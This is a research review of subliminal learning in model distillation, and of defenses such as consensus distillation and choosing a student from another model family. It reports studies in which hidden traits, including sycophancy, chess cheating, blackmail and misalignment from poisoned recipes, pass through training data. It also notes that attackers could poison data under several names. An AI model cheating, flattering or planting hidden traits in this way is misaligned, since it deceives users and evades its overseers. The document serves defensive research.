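A student trained on equal shares of two teachers' answers learns roughly the average of their word choices. If a base model outputs "owl" 10% of the time, one teacher outputs it 30% of the time, and the other stays at 10%, the average is 20%, so the second teacher halves the increase but doesn't remove it. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If one teacher multiplies a token's probability by 1 + δ and the other leaves it unchanged, the average multiplies it by 1 + δ/2.

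Experiments with real mixtures mostly agree. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) took 10,000 examples from a teacher that loved a particular animal and replaced some with unbiased ones. The student's preference for the animal rose with the share of biased examples. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) replaced 5% to 20% of a biased teacher's answers with those of a weaker trusted model. The student picked up less of the trait but also gained less math skill.

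It is less clear whether the share of bad data matters or the amount. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, studied this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They trained one copy to be sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users' false statements, and had it write sequences of 20 random numbers. They trained a second copy to correct such statements, then fine-tuned it on between 100 and 8,000 of the sequences. The second copy's sycophancy jumped to about 94% at about 250 sequences and stayed within roughly 10 points of that as the number of sequences grew.

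If the same threshold applied to large models and real datasets, mixing teachers would be nearly useless. Four teachers that divided 100,000 prompts equally would each write 25,000 answers, a hundred times the threshold. However, Vir and Bhatnagar varied how many of the bad teacher's sequences the student saw, and never mixed them with another teacher's. They also measured sycophancy crudely, with a small text-similarity model. All their models trained on number sequences, including controls that learned from ordinary GPT-2, lost about 25% on a reasoning benchmark, so the training had effects beyond passing on a trait.

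Subliminal learning usually takes tens of thousands of examples. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave the teacher a favorite animal by adding a fixed vector, d, to its internal activations, and had the student try to recover d from the teacher's number sequences. Given the teacher's full probabilities for every token, the student recovered d almost exactly from a few hundred sequences. Given only the numbers the teacher had sampled, as in an ordinary dataset, it recovered d much less accurately, even from tens of thousands of sequences. A small dataset therefore contains the trait, but the randomness of the teacher's sampling obscures it.

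To a first approximation, training pushes the student's own vector, s, in the direction

F(d − s) + noise, where the noise has covariance F/N

Here F is a matrix that measures how strongly each internal direction affects the student's output on the number task, and N is the number of training tokens. More data reduces the noise, so the student can get closer to d before the noise dominates.

Chen and colleagues did not apply this to several teachers, but the extension is simple if the teachers all share the student's base model. When m teachers write equal shares of a dataset, the average of their vectors replaces d. With four teachers, a trait that only one of them has enters at a quarter of its strength, while the noise stays the same. A weak trait might then be lost in the noise, but a strong one should survive in weaker form. The same reasoning counts against publishing the teacher's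 token probabilities along with its answers, which some builders might do to help students learn faster.

A milder trait can also be harder to notice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a model trained on ordinary recipes mixed with 20% deliberately poisoned fish recipes seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave misaligned answers to questions related to fish or the sea. These answers became more common as the poisoned share rose from 10% to 30%. The poisoned recipes were openly harmful, unlike most teacher-borne traits, but a router could similarly concentrate a trait in one subject by sending every prompt on that subject to the same bad teacher. Random assignment avoids this, which seems worth scoring 3 points lower than PerSyn.

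Adding teachers also adds their traits. Suppose each candidate teacher has an independent 20% chance of carrying a particular trait. A dataset from one teacher then has a 20% chance of containing the trait, while a dataset from four has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of containing at least some of it. That higher risk would be worth taking for date confusion, which Google DeepMind could dilute steadily, but not for blackmail, which a few of Gemini's answers were enough to pass on.

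### Training on what the teachers agree about

Narang and colleagues developed consensus distillation to give each teacher something closer to a veto. They start with several datasets meant to teach the same skill but from different sources, such as competing vendors. If the sources are independent, the skill should appear in most of the datasets, while any particular flaw should appear in only a few.

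The procedure, which they call Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each source's dataset. Each copy becomes a teacher, and its predictions show what that dataset teaches, including flaws that nobody has noticed.
2. Write a new answer to every prompt in the datasets. At each token, all the teachers see the same prompt and the same partial answer, and a consensus rule combines their probabilities for the next token. The program draws a token from the combined probabilities, adds it to the answer, and repeats.
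3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers. This copy is the student.

Under the minimum rule, a token's score is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it:

score(v) = min over i of pᵢ(v)

The base-relative rule looks at how each teacher has changed since the base model, cᵢ(v) = pᵢ(v) − p₀(v), where p₀ is the base model's probability. It has three cases:

- If every teacher has raised the token's probability, the score is p₀(v) plus the smallest increase.
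- If every teacher has lowered it, the score is p₀(v) minus the smallest decrease.
- If the teachers disagree about the direction, or any of them has left the probability unchanged, the score is simply p₀(v).

Both rules then divide each score by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

Narang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two teachers and three possible tokens. Both teachers have learned to favor A, but they differ on B and C.

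| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Minimum rule, scores | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| **Minimum rule, result** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-relative rule, scores | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **Base-relative rule, result** | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The minimum rule gives A a probability of 1, because each of the other tokens has a teacher that gives it a probability of 0. The teachers raised A by 0.40 and 0.28, so the base-relative rule adds the smaller increase, 0.28, to the base model's 0.10. It leaves B and C at their base values, and dividing by the total of 1.28 gives the last row. If A is part of the skill the builder wants, the minimum rule is the better choice here.

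The base-relative rule does better when the teachers share no change from the base model. For example, with the same base model as before, teacher 1 might give the three tokens 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03, while teacher 2 gives them 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. The minimum scores are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03, which become 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23 when divided by their sum. B is then more likely than in the base model, even though teacher 2 gave it only 0.05. The base-relative rule instead returns the base model's 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, because no token's probability moved in the same direction in both teachers.

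The second rule is therefore safer when the base model doesn't have the unwanted trait. If it does, falling back on the base model will preserve the trait.

### What the students kept and what they lost

The simplest test used two sources that both taught Qwen3-8B to end its answers with a line beginning "Joke:". One source also taught it to begin with "Eagle:", and the other with "Topaz:". After consensus distillation with the minimum rule, the student ended 301 of 320 answers with the joke line and never produced either opening.

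To test subliminal learning, Narang and colleagues kept the joke lines but replaced the visible openings with number sequences that the base model had written under a hidden instruction to prefer pandas or eagles. With the base-relative rule, 86% of the student's replies still contained the joke marker, and its excess animal preference over the base model was 0.55 percentage points. That excess came entirely from pandas, which the student named in 103 of 2,000 answers, compared with 92 for the base model. The student named eagles slightly less often than the base model.

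This is a fairly demanding test of protection. The teachers and the student all started from the same weights, which left the shared-weights route open, so the consensus rule had to keep the signal out of the text. The test of capability is much weaker. It measured only whether the final line began with the right marker, not whether the joke was good or whether the student had learned anything difficult.

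A more practical experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify the intent behind requests like those people make to a voice assistant. All four sources contained the same classification examples, along with medical advice that was harmful in one, two or three of the sources and sound in the rest. Before this training, the model classified 65.8% of requests correctly and gave 1 bad medical answer out of 80. Teachers trained on the harmful advice gave 39 to 46 bad answers.

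Narang and colleagues compared consensus with two cheaper ways of combining sources. Pooling trains one model on all the data. Merging averages the teachers' adapters, small sets of added weights that store what each teacher learned in fine-tuning.

| Method | Bad answers out of 80, one harmful source | Two harmful sources | Three harmful sources | Intent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 17 | 19 | 34 | 85.0–86.4% |
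| Merged adapters | 5 | 19 | 29 | 87.2% |
| Minimum rule, teachers answering directly | 8 | 13 | 13 | 86.7–87.8% |
| Base-relative rule, teachers answering directly | 3 | 4 | 3 | 86.7–86.9% |
| Student trained with the base-relative rule | 4 | 3 | 2 | 86.4–87.5% |

The student gave bad medical answers 2.5% to 5.0% of the time, even when three of the four sources were harmful, because one sound teacher was enough to block a change. It lost almost no accuracy on this task compared with training on pooled data. Each test had only 80 medical answers, so the small differences between the consensus rows mean little. But when three sources were harmful, the gap between the student and the pooled model was far too large to be chance.

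The base-relative rule did lower scores on a harder part of the same task, which was to extract details such as a date or a name from each request. With one harmful source, the rule scored 72.4, compared with 75.9 for merging. With two, it scored 71.4, compared with 74.6 for pooling. The minimum rule lost a point at most, so the larger drop seems to come from falling back on a base model that was bad at the task, scoring 41.2 before training. These scores are for the teachers answering together, and the students' scores may differ.

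The experiment's design also made consensus easier. Every source contained identical examples of the useful skill, and the harmful teachers differed from each other only in random seed. Real vendors would cover different topics in different styles, so their models would agree less often on the next token.

Results were worse in a less tidy experiment. Five of its six sources mixed harmful medical advice with joke lines, and the sixth mixed sound advice with joke lines. None of the sources shared examples. When the teachers answered directly under the base-relative rule, they gave 5 bad medical answers out of 320 and kept 251 joke lines. The student trained on their answers gave 12 bad answers and kept 203 joke lines. A model trained on the pooled data gave 28 bad answers and kept 280 joke lines. The student was safer than the pooled model, but its rate of joke lines was 24 percentage points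 lower. Narang and colleagues caution that they did not fully match the runs or the judging, so distillation may not account for the whole drop from teachers to student.

A builder could instead require agreement on whole answers, keeping an answer only if every teacher assigns it a reasonably high probability. In the voice-assistant experiment, this method returned only one or two answers out of 80 on medical prompts. It produced no bad advice, but it would leave a builder with almost no dataset.

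### Skills that one source lacks

Requiring unanimity can remove useful skills as easily as harmful traits. Narang and colleagues tested this by deleting the joke lines from one of four sources. Under the minimum rule, the joke line then appeared in none of 128 answers. The student would likewise not have learned a programming technique that only three of the four sources covered.

Their remedy is a quorum rule, which takes the q-th highest probability among the teachers instead of the lowest. If four teachers give a token probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.01, the minimum is 0.01, while a three-of-four quorum gives 0.80. With this quorum, the joke line reappeared in 104 of 128 answers, and in 115 of 128 answers from the student trained on them. None of these answers began with a source's private opening.

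The quorum also lets in any harm that enough sources share. In the medical experiment, a three-of-four quorum produced 1 bad answer out of 80 with one harmful source, 13 with two, and 36 with three. To keep a skill and block a harm, the builder needs

number of sources with the harm < q ≤ number of sources with the skill

A builder can estimate how many sources teach a skill by looking at what they cover, but can only guess how many share an unknown trait, because the method is meant to block traits that nobody has identified.

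If flaws are independent, the guess doesn't have to be very good. If each source has a 20% chance of carrying a given trait, as assumed earlier, the chance that all four have it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and the chance that at least three have it is 2.7%. Both are far below the 59% chance that plain mixing includes some of it. A three-of-four quorum therefore seems a sensible default for sources that cover somewhat different material, and unanimity for sources that all cover the same skill.

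Adding more teachers does not by itself make unanimity too strict. In a pilot with eight teachers that had all learned the joke line, the minimum rule kept the line in 117 of 128 answers, while a quorum of three kept it in 122. Unanimity works less well when a teacher never learned the skill or expresses it differently.

Differences in wording can be nearly as damaging as a missing skill. When one source wrote "Joke:" and another wrote "Humor:", the minimum rule kept either marker in only 5 of 128 answers. Narang and colleagues fixed this by having each teacher draft several short continuations at every step. If two teachers' drafts had similar meanings, the method raised each teacher's probability for the first token of the other's draft, which restored a marker in 111 of 128 answers. But "Joke" and "Humor" are near-synonyms, and the matching compared the labels alone. Two valid proofs of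 a theorem can differ from the first line onward, and it is hard to see how short drafts would show that they reach the same conclusion.

### The extra work

With m sources, consensus distillation takes m + 1 fine-tuning runs, one for each teacher and one for the student. Writing the new answers takes m model evaluations per token under the minimum or quorum rule, and m + 1 under the base-relative rule because the base model must also run. With four sources, that means five fine-tuning runs instead of one, and four or five evaluations per token instead of the one needed with a single teacher.

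Fine-tuning takes less compute than the number of runs suggests, because each teacher trains only on its own source. In the voice-assistant experiment, the four teachers took 540 training steps each and the student took 200, for a total of 2,360, compared with 1,079 for the pooled model. The student learned from only 4,096 regenerated answers, so regenerating a whole dataset and training on all of it would take more compute.

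Matching different wordings adds much more computation. Narang and colleagues had each teacher write four drafts of up to six tokens at every step, so each teacher generated up to 24 extra tokens for every token in the answer. That may be practical for short chat replies, but long chains of reasoning would take a great deal of computation.

After training, the student runs alone and costs no more to run than any other model of its size. A dataset builder could also publish the regenerated answers, and would then pay once for everyone who fine-tunes on them. However, Narang and colleagues tested only students with the same base model as the teachers.

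### When the teachers are not independent

Consensus requires records of which source supplied each example, because each teacher has to train on a single source. Builders who buy data under contract will have these records, but those who start from a popular open mixture may not, since its parts may themselves be mixtures whose origins nobody recorded.

The assumption that teachers' flaws are independent is more doubtful. Three vendors may all have used the same model to write their answers, in which case its traits will win any vote. The companies behind different models may also have trained them on each other's outputs, or under the same censorship rules. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could create a majority by uploading poisoned data under several names. They did not test attackers who know the rule and adapt to it, or datasets that different groups collected independently.

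*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes the method as useful when a minority of the datasets for a task carry a subliminal trait. It notes that the method does not prevent subliminal learning from any individual dataset, which is accurate because each teacher picks up its own source's trait before the consensus rule suppresses it. The method therefore does not help a builder who has only one dataset. However, the medical results suggest that the limit to a minority is too strict for the base-relative rule, at least when one source is known to be sound and the harm is easy to see.

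The experiments also differ from what most builders would mean by drawing on several teachers, because Narang and colleagues' teachers were all copies of one model. They divided text into the same tokens and had similar phrasing. Models from different developers usually have different token vocabularies, so the rules cannot directly compare their probabilities. For closed models, the builder also needs a service that returns token probabilities and can continue a text that another model began. Narang and colleagues got the rules to work through such services with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Kimi K2.6, but in each case the "teachers" were one model with different instructions, and there was no student.

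A builder who wants to combine, say, DeepSeek, Gemma and Nemotron would therefore generate a dataset with each, fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset, and apply the consensus rule to the three copies. The final answers would come from the copies, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters in the experiments. If the original teachers were much stronger than these copies, the student could lose ability on hard problems, as it can with any weaker teacher, in addition to whatever the consensus rule removes. Narang and colleagues did not test competition math or difficult programming.

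## What does a student lose by learning from another model family?

A student probably loses no more than a point or two on average, provided the fine-tuner can find a base model from another family that is as good as the one they give up. Students seem to learn slightly better from related teachers, but much of the apparent family advantage in published comparisons exists because one family's models teach all students well. A fine-tuner who has to use a weaker base model can lose far more, over 20 points in one set of math tests.

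In return, the fine-tuner nearly closes the shared-weights route and leaves the content route open.

### Which pairs pass traits on

Cloud and colleagues repeated their animal experiment with teachers and students that had different base models. They ran each pairing at least five times, with a different animal each time. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not those of Qwen2.5. Different GPT models also generally didn't influence each other, except for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (saved set of weights).

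GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o behave like one model when it comes to passing on traits, although they look like two generations of a product. Open models can also be more closely related than their names suggest. AM-Thinking-v1, from the Chinese property company Beike, and ReasonRank-32B, a model for ranking search results, both descend from Qwen2.5-32B. A Qwen2.5-32B student trained on AM-Thinking-v1's answers therefore has the same base as its teacher, even if the dataset's label suggests otherwise.

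Later experiments found that transfer between families is weak but not zero. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences written by a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. They ran each setting only once at this scale, but a smaller version with two runs per student showed the same gap.

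Learning from another model family matters as a protection because a teacher that shares the student's base model can pass on more than a favorite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen model into cheating at a computer chess game and had it write number sequences. Students with the same base model that trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model.

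### Why the signal is mostly private to one model

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that an instruction such as "you love cats" acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that training on numbers the teacher generates installs a similar vector in the student. Different models represent the same idea with different vectors, so numbers that push one model toward "cat" may not push another toward any particular idea.

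They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. For each of ten traits, they extracted a vector from each model and checked whether adding it helped that model predict text written under the influence of the trait. Their measure was

relative improvement = (loss without the vector − loss with it) / loss without the vector

where loss is the model's average surprise per token. A model's vector reliably helped it predict its own biased text. But Olmo's vectors made Olmo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, and had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's ordinary prose.

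When Blank and colleagues paired Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with Olmo-3-7B-Think, the vectors helped with prediction in every combination. Both models come from Olmo 3 7B, so swapping one for the other would probably give a fine-tuner little protection. However, they did not train students across the two models in this test.

### A different base model in the same family

The fine-tuner may not need to switch model families. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small research models with public training histories, which made it possible to vary one shared property at a time. Each model starts pretraining from random weights, and two models that share those weights can still become different base models if they are trained on the same text in a different order.

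Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than every control student's. The last column gives the typical rise in the probability of naming the animal among students that passed this test.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
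|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Most of the drop in trait transfer occurred within the Pythia family. Moving from Pythia to OLMo, which has a different architecture, gave no clear further benefit. If larger models behave the same way, someone fine-tuning on Qwen-written data could get most of the protection against subliminal learning by choosing a Qwen student of a different size.

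A different base model makes strong transfer unlikely but does not rule it out. Developers sometimes make a small model by cutting down a larger one, as Nvidia did when it made Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B from Llama 3.1 8B, and none of these studies tested how well traits pass between such a pair. Some rises were also much larger than the typical one, reaching 61 points between Pythia models that differed in both random weights and data order. Tang and colleagues note that their strongest results between Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' language ability, so these extremes may be rare in practice.

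### What still gets through

Using a different base model does little to block traits carried in the content of the answers, as Conmy found with Llama. According to Feng and colleagues, another 2026 study found that slants carried by ordinary instruction answers passed between model families.

Preference data can also carry traits across model families. A preference dataset pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and a student learns to favor the better one. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) found that subsets of ordinary preference datasets can have hidden effects on a model's behavior that persist across different architectures. Hu and colleagues, in their work on describing subliminal effects in words, also found that sycophancy and misalignment transferred to several different student models.

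Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title as Aden-Ali and colleagues' paper, set out a theory of why this should happen. It assumes that a model's probability of giving response r to prompt p, under a background instruction s, approximately follows

log probability of r ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a vector for the instruction, and ψ(p, r) is a vector for the prompt-response pair. Training without an instruction mainly moves the model's default φ toward the sum of the ψ vectors in the dataset. An instruction to be sycophantic would shift φ in a particular direction. If the ψ vectors of many examples point even slightly in that direction, training shifts the default φ the same way, and the student behaves as if told to be sycophantic. The theory also assumes that ψ is roughly the same across models, in which case the same dataset pushes them all the same way.

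That assumption seems more plausible for prose than for random numbers. Two models trained on much of the same internet text should associate similar sentences with flattery, but there is little reason for them to associate the same numbers with cats. This would explain why number sequences mostly fail to transfer traits between families while ordinary answers often succeed. It also means that the defense is weakest for the material that open instruction datasets contain.

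### The 2024 case for staying in the family

The idea that a student learns best from a teacher in its own model family owes much to Xu, Jiang and colleagues' *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024). They had 20 teachers from seven families answer the same 100,000 instructions, then fine-tuned five small base models on each teacher's answers. They scored each student by its average win rate on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where another model compares the student's answers with GPT-4's.

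Three students, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, gained more from teachers in their own family than the other students did from those teachers. Gemma-2-2B did best when trained on answers from Gemma-2-2b-it, Google's instruction-tuned version of the same model. Xu and colleagues called this pattern "Family's Help".

The two students based on Llama are missing from that list, and one of them is a clear counterexample. On a second set of instructions, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B averaged 16.2 when Qwen2.5-72B wrote the answers and 14.9 when Gemma-2-9b did, but only 8.9 with Llama-3.1-70B, about 7 points lower than with Qwen. Gemma and Qwen models were the best teachers for all five students, so it is harder to tell how much the Gemma and Qwen students gained from having a teacher in their own family.

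Xu and colleagues also tried to predict which teacher would suit which student. Their compatibility-adjusted reward is

CAR = r / (1 + 3L)

where r is the average quality of the teacher's answers, according to a separate reward model, and L is the student's average loss on those answers before training. A teacher with quality 10 and loss 0.5 scores 4.0, while one with quality 11 and loss 0.8 scores 3.2, so the second teacher's better answers don't make up for being harder for the student to predict.

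Ranking teachers by CAR gave an average correlation of 0.889 with the students' actual results, while ranking them by the quality score alone, which ignores the student, gave 0.871. Including compatibility raised the correlation from 0.75 to 0.81 for Qwen2.5-3B but hardly changed it for the other students. This suggests that a teacher that works well for one student will mostly work well for others.

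### Separating kinship from good teaching

The best data for checking this come from *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Eleven teacher models answered the same 5,000 math problems, and the team trained five base models as students on each teacher's answers. They repeated everything three times and averaged the students' scores on four math benchmarks.

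Five of the teachers belong to the Qwen family. Another five are related to neither Qwen nor Llama: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, Mistral's Magistral-Small and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Below are the averages of the published scores within each group, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Student | Average with Qwen teachers | Average with unrelated teachers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
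| Qwen3-14B | 75.6 | 67.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.3 | 48.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 42.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6 | 25.1 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1 | 19.7 | 6.4 |

The Qwen students did about 8 points better with Qwen teachers, but so did the Llama student, by 6.4 points, even though it isn't related to them. Kinship might therefore explain only the remaining 1.8 points. Even this may be too high, because the stronger students had more room for large gaps. Qwen2.5-3B, which scored closest to the Llama student, had practically the same gap as it did.

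The eleventh teacher, Nvidia's Nemotron-Super, is based on Llama, so its results show what the Llama student could gain from a teacher in its own family. The student scored 23.7 when trained on Nemotron's answers, compared with 28.2 on Qwen3-4B-Thinking's and 28.1 on DeepSeek-R1's. Yang and colleagues found no simple rule for pairing teachers and students by size or family. But they tested only one student from outside the Qwen family, so their data can't establish how large the effect of a shared family is.

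The same data show that this defense can lower scores sharply if the outside student is poorly chosen. When a fine-tuner with Qwen-written math answers swaps a Qwen2.5-7B student for Llama-3.1-8B, the average score falls from 50.2 to 26.1, a loss of 24.1 points. But the same swap lowers the score by 23.0 points when the answers come from the unrelated teachers. So only about 1 point of the loss comes from separating teacher and student, and the other 23 come from Llama-3.1-8B being a worse starting point for math.

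### Is familiar text better training data?

The familiarity of a teacher's answers is a weak guide to how well a student will perform after training on them, because text that the student could almost have written itself doesn't teach it much. This weakens one reason to expect a larger kinship effect, which is that a relative's answers should be more familiar to the student. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the answers' average surprisal (how improbable they were under the student model) had a correlation of only 0.49 with the student's final performance. Among six teachers that they compared closely, Magistral-Small's answers had the lowest surprisal for Qwen2.5-7B, yet the student scored 47.6 with them, compared with 52.0 for Qwen3-8B's answers, which had slightly higher surprisal.

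Yang and colleagues did much better with a measure they call the rank-surprisal ratio:

RSR = sum of min(rank, 100) / sum of surprisal

Both sums run over the tokens of an answer. A token's rank is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens, and its surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave it. A token that the student ranks second with a probability of 10% adds 2 to the numerator and 2.3 to the denominator. One that it ranks fiftieth with a probability of 0.1% adds 50 and 6.9. An answer therefore has a low ratio when the student gives its tokens low probabilities but still ranks them near the top of its list. The ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 with final performance, and 200 answers per teacher were enough to calculate the ratio.

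A fine-tuner could use this ratio to check whether a dataset suits a student from another model family before paying for the training. But Yang and colleagues used it to compare several datasets for one student, and did not test whether it can compare several students on one dataset.

The answer-selection study, by a different team also led by an author named Hu, supports the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues found that the answers requiring the smallest changes to a student came from its own family more often than chance would predict. But 64% to 67% of the answers their full method selected came from other families. Answers from another family can evidently suit a student well, even if those from its own family have a slight advantage.

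### Could kinship explain the best teachers?

*Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* provides what looks like the strongest evidence that a student learns better from a related teacher. It found that AM-Thinking-v1 was a better teacher than Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 for Qwen2.5-32B, which is also AM-Thinking-v1's base model.

| Benchmark | AM-Thinking-v1 (same base model) | Qwen3-235B (same developer) | DeepSeek-R1 (other developer) |
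|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 70.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.2 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| MATH500 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 95.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 | 59.6 | 57.0 |
| Average | 80.2 | 73.8 | 69.1 |

On three of the four benchmarks, the order is what we would expect if students learn better from more closely related teachers. The student also had a lower loss on AM-Thinking-v1's answers throughout training. This is unsurprising, since the teacher began as an exact copy of the student, so those weights could be trained to produce such answers.

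Kinship could therefore explain some or all of the 11-point gap between AM-Thinking-v1 and DeepSeek-R1. But the teachers also differ in ability and style, and these causes can't be separated with only one student. Qwen3-235B's answers were slightly harder to predict than DeepSeek-R1's for a 32-billion-parameter model used to check them, though they should have been easier if all Qwen models wrote alike. Any large kinship effect here probably comes from the shared base model rather than a shared developer.

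Other results fit that guess. The Gemma student in Xu and colleagues' study learned best from its own tuned version. Miranda and colleagues' Olmo teacher also worked well only for a student built on the same base model. A fine-tuner can't keep the benefit of a shared base model while blocking traits that pass through shared weights.

Dubiński and colleagues found one way the bonus might arise. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer ordinary instructions unrelated to counting. After training on these answers, a student with the same base model counted letters correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%. So the shared-weights route can pass on useful skills as well as unwanted traits, and a student with another base model would presumably miss both. The loss should be small when the dataset teaches the wanted skills explicitly.

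In the OpenThoughts comparison, QwQ-32B was about two points better than DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. QwQ-32B and its student are both Qwen models, but they differ in size, so they can't have the same weights. Whatever they have in common must come from similar training data or style.

Yang and colleagues' results make such an effect plausible. QwQ was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 by 3.4 to 5.4 points for the three smaller Qwen students and by 0.3 points for Qwen3-14B, but it was a point worse for the Llama student. QwQ's entire advantage in OpenThoughts could therefore come from belonging to the same model family as the student. The effect here is larger than the 1.8-point average because it concerns one particular pair of teachers, and a single Llama student is weak evidence for either figure.

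### When the models have different vocabularies

All of these comparisons use training on text, which can be used to train any student. Some training methods use more than the text, and they are harder to apply when the teacher and student come from different families.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for every next token, and the student adjusts its probabilities to match. These probabilities give the student much more information than a finished answer does, but the two models must divide text into the same tokens. If one model treats "unbelievable" as a single token and the other splits it into "un", "believ" and "able", the first model has no prediction to compare with the second's prediction of what follows "un".

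A fine-tuner can compare only the tokens that both vocabularies share, as Tang and colleagues did, or convert one model's probabilities into the other's tokens. Some tasks allow an easier solution. *DecisionRank* (2026) describes training small models to rank search results by matching the teacher's judgments of the items instead of its tokens. A Qwen3-1.7B student's score rose from 39.7 to 64.7 with a Gemma 4 teacher and to 63.9 with a Qwen3.8 teacher, so this student lost nothing by learning from another family.

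With ordinary text, the losses can be larger. In *CompassOPD* (2026), a Qwen3-4B student's reasoning improved steadily with a Qwen3 teacher, but its gains soon leveled off with a small Qwen3.5 teacher, even though the student had first trained on that teacher's answers. Using a much stronger Qwen3.5 teacher made little difference. *CompassOPD* treats Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 as separate families, so these difficulties can arise even between two generations from one developer. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that a small student improved with on-policy distillation from another family but remained behind a student trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no teacher.

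Losing the ability to train on a teacher's probabilities may be good for safety. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Sharing the teacher's base model did not consistently increase transfer in their controlled comparisons. The training text never mentioned bears, but students still had access to the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear". In a variant that compared only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal names eliminated almost all transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

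Using a student from another model family therefore gives much less protection if the student learns from token probabilities. An ordinary open dataset contains only text, so the vocabulary problem doesn't arise for someone who downloads one.

Some fine-tuners will also find it hard to switch model families for practical reasons. An adapter trained for one base model won't work on another. A team may have written its prompts, tests and serving software around a particular model, or need one that fits in a phone's memory. If the other families have no good model of that size, the team has to accept a weaker student, and the penalty may be closer to 23 points than to one.

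### How large is the penalty?

For text-only training with an equally good student from another family, the best estimate of the loss on math is 0 to 2 points, though particular teacher-student pairs may lose 4 or 5. The loss could be larger relative to a student that shares the teacher's base model, but the 11-point gap in the AM-Thinking-v1 comparison is better treated as an upper limit for that case than as an estimate. For chat, Xu and colleagues' results support the view that students learn better from teachers in their own family, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and at least one student did better with a teacher from another family.

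A clean experiment would need at least two students and two teachers. Call the families A and B, and let S(A, B) be the score of a student from family A trained on answers from a teacher in family B. The benefit of kinship is then

k = ½ × {[S(A, A) − S(A, B)] − [S(B, A) − S(B, B)]}

Suppose the A student scores 52 with the A teacher and 48 with the B teacher, while the B student scores 47 with the A teacher and 46 with the B teacher. The A teacher is better for both students, by 4 points for the A student and 1 point for the B student. Half the difference between those gains, 1.5 points, is the benefit of learning from a teacher in the same family. The subtraction removes any general advantage of one teacher or one student, as long as these advantages are additive.

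The experimenters should keep the prompts, the number and length of the answers, and the rules for discarding wrong answers the same. The two students should be of similar size and start with similar scores, since otherwise a one-point change may not mean the same thing for both. The training settings should be tuned separately for each student, because settings chosen for Qwen could put Llama at a disadvantage, and each run should be repeated several times to detect an effect of only a point or two. The experimenters should also include a student from the teacher's family whose base model differs from the teacher's, and test every student for unwanted traits. That would show whether a fine-tuner can keep most of the benefit of a same-family teacher while blocking the traits that pass through shared weights.

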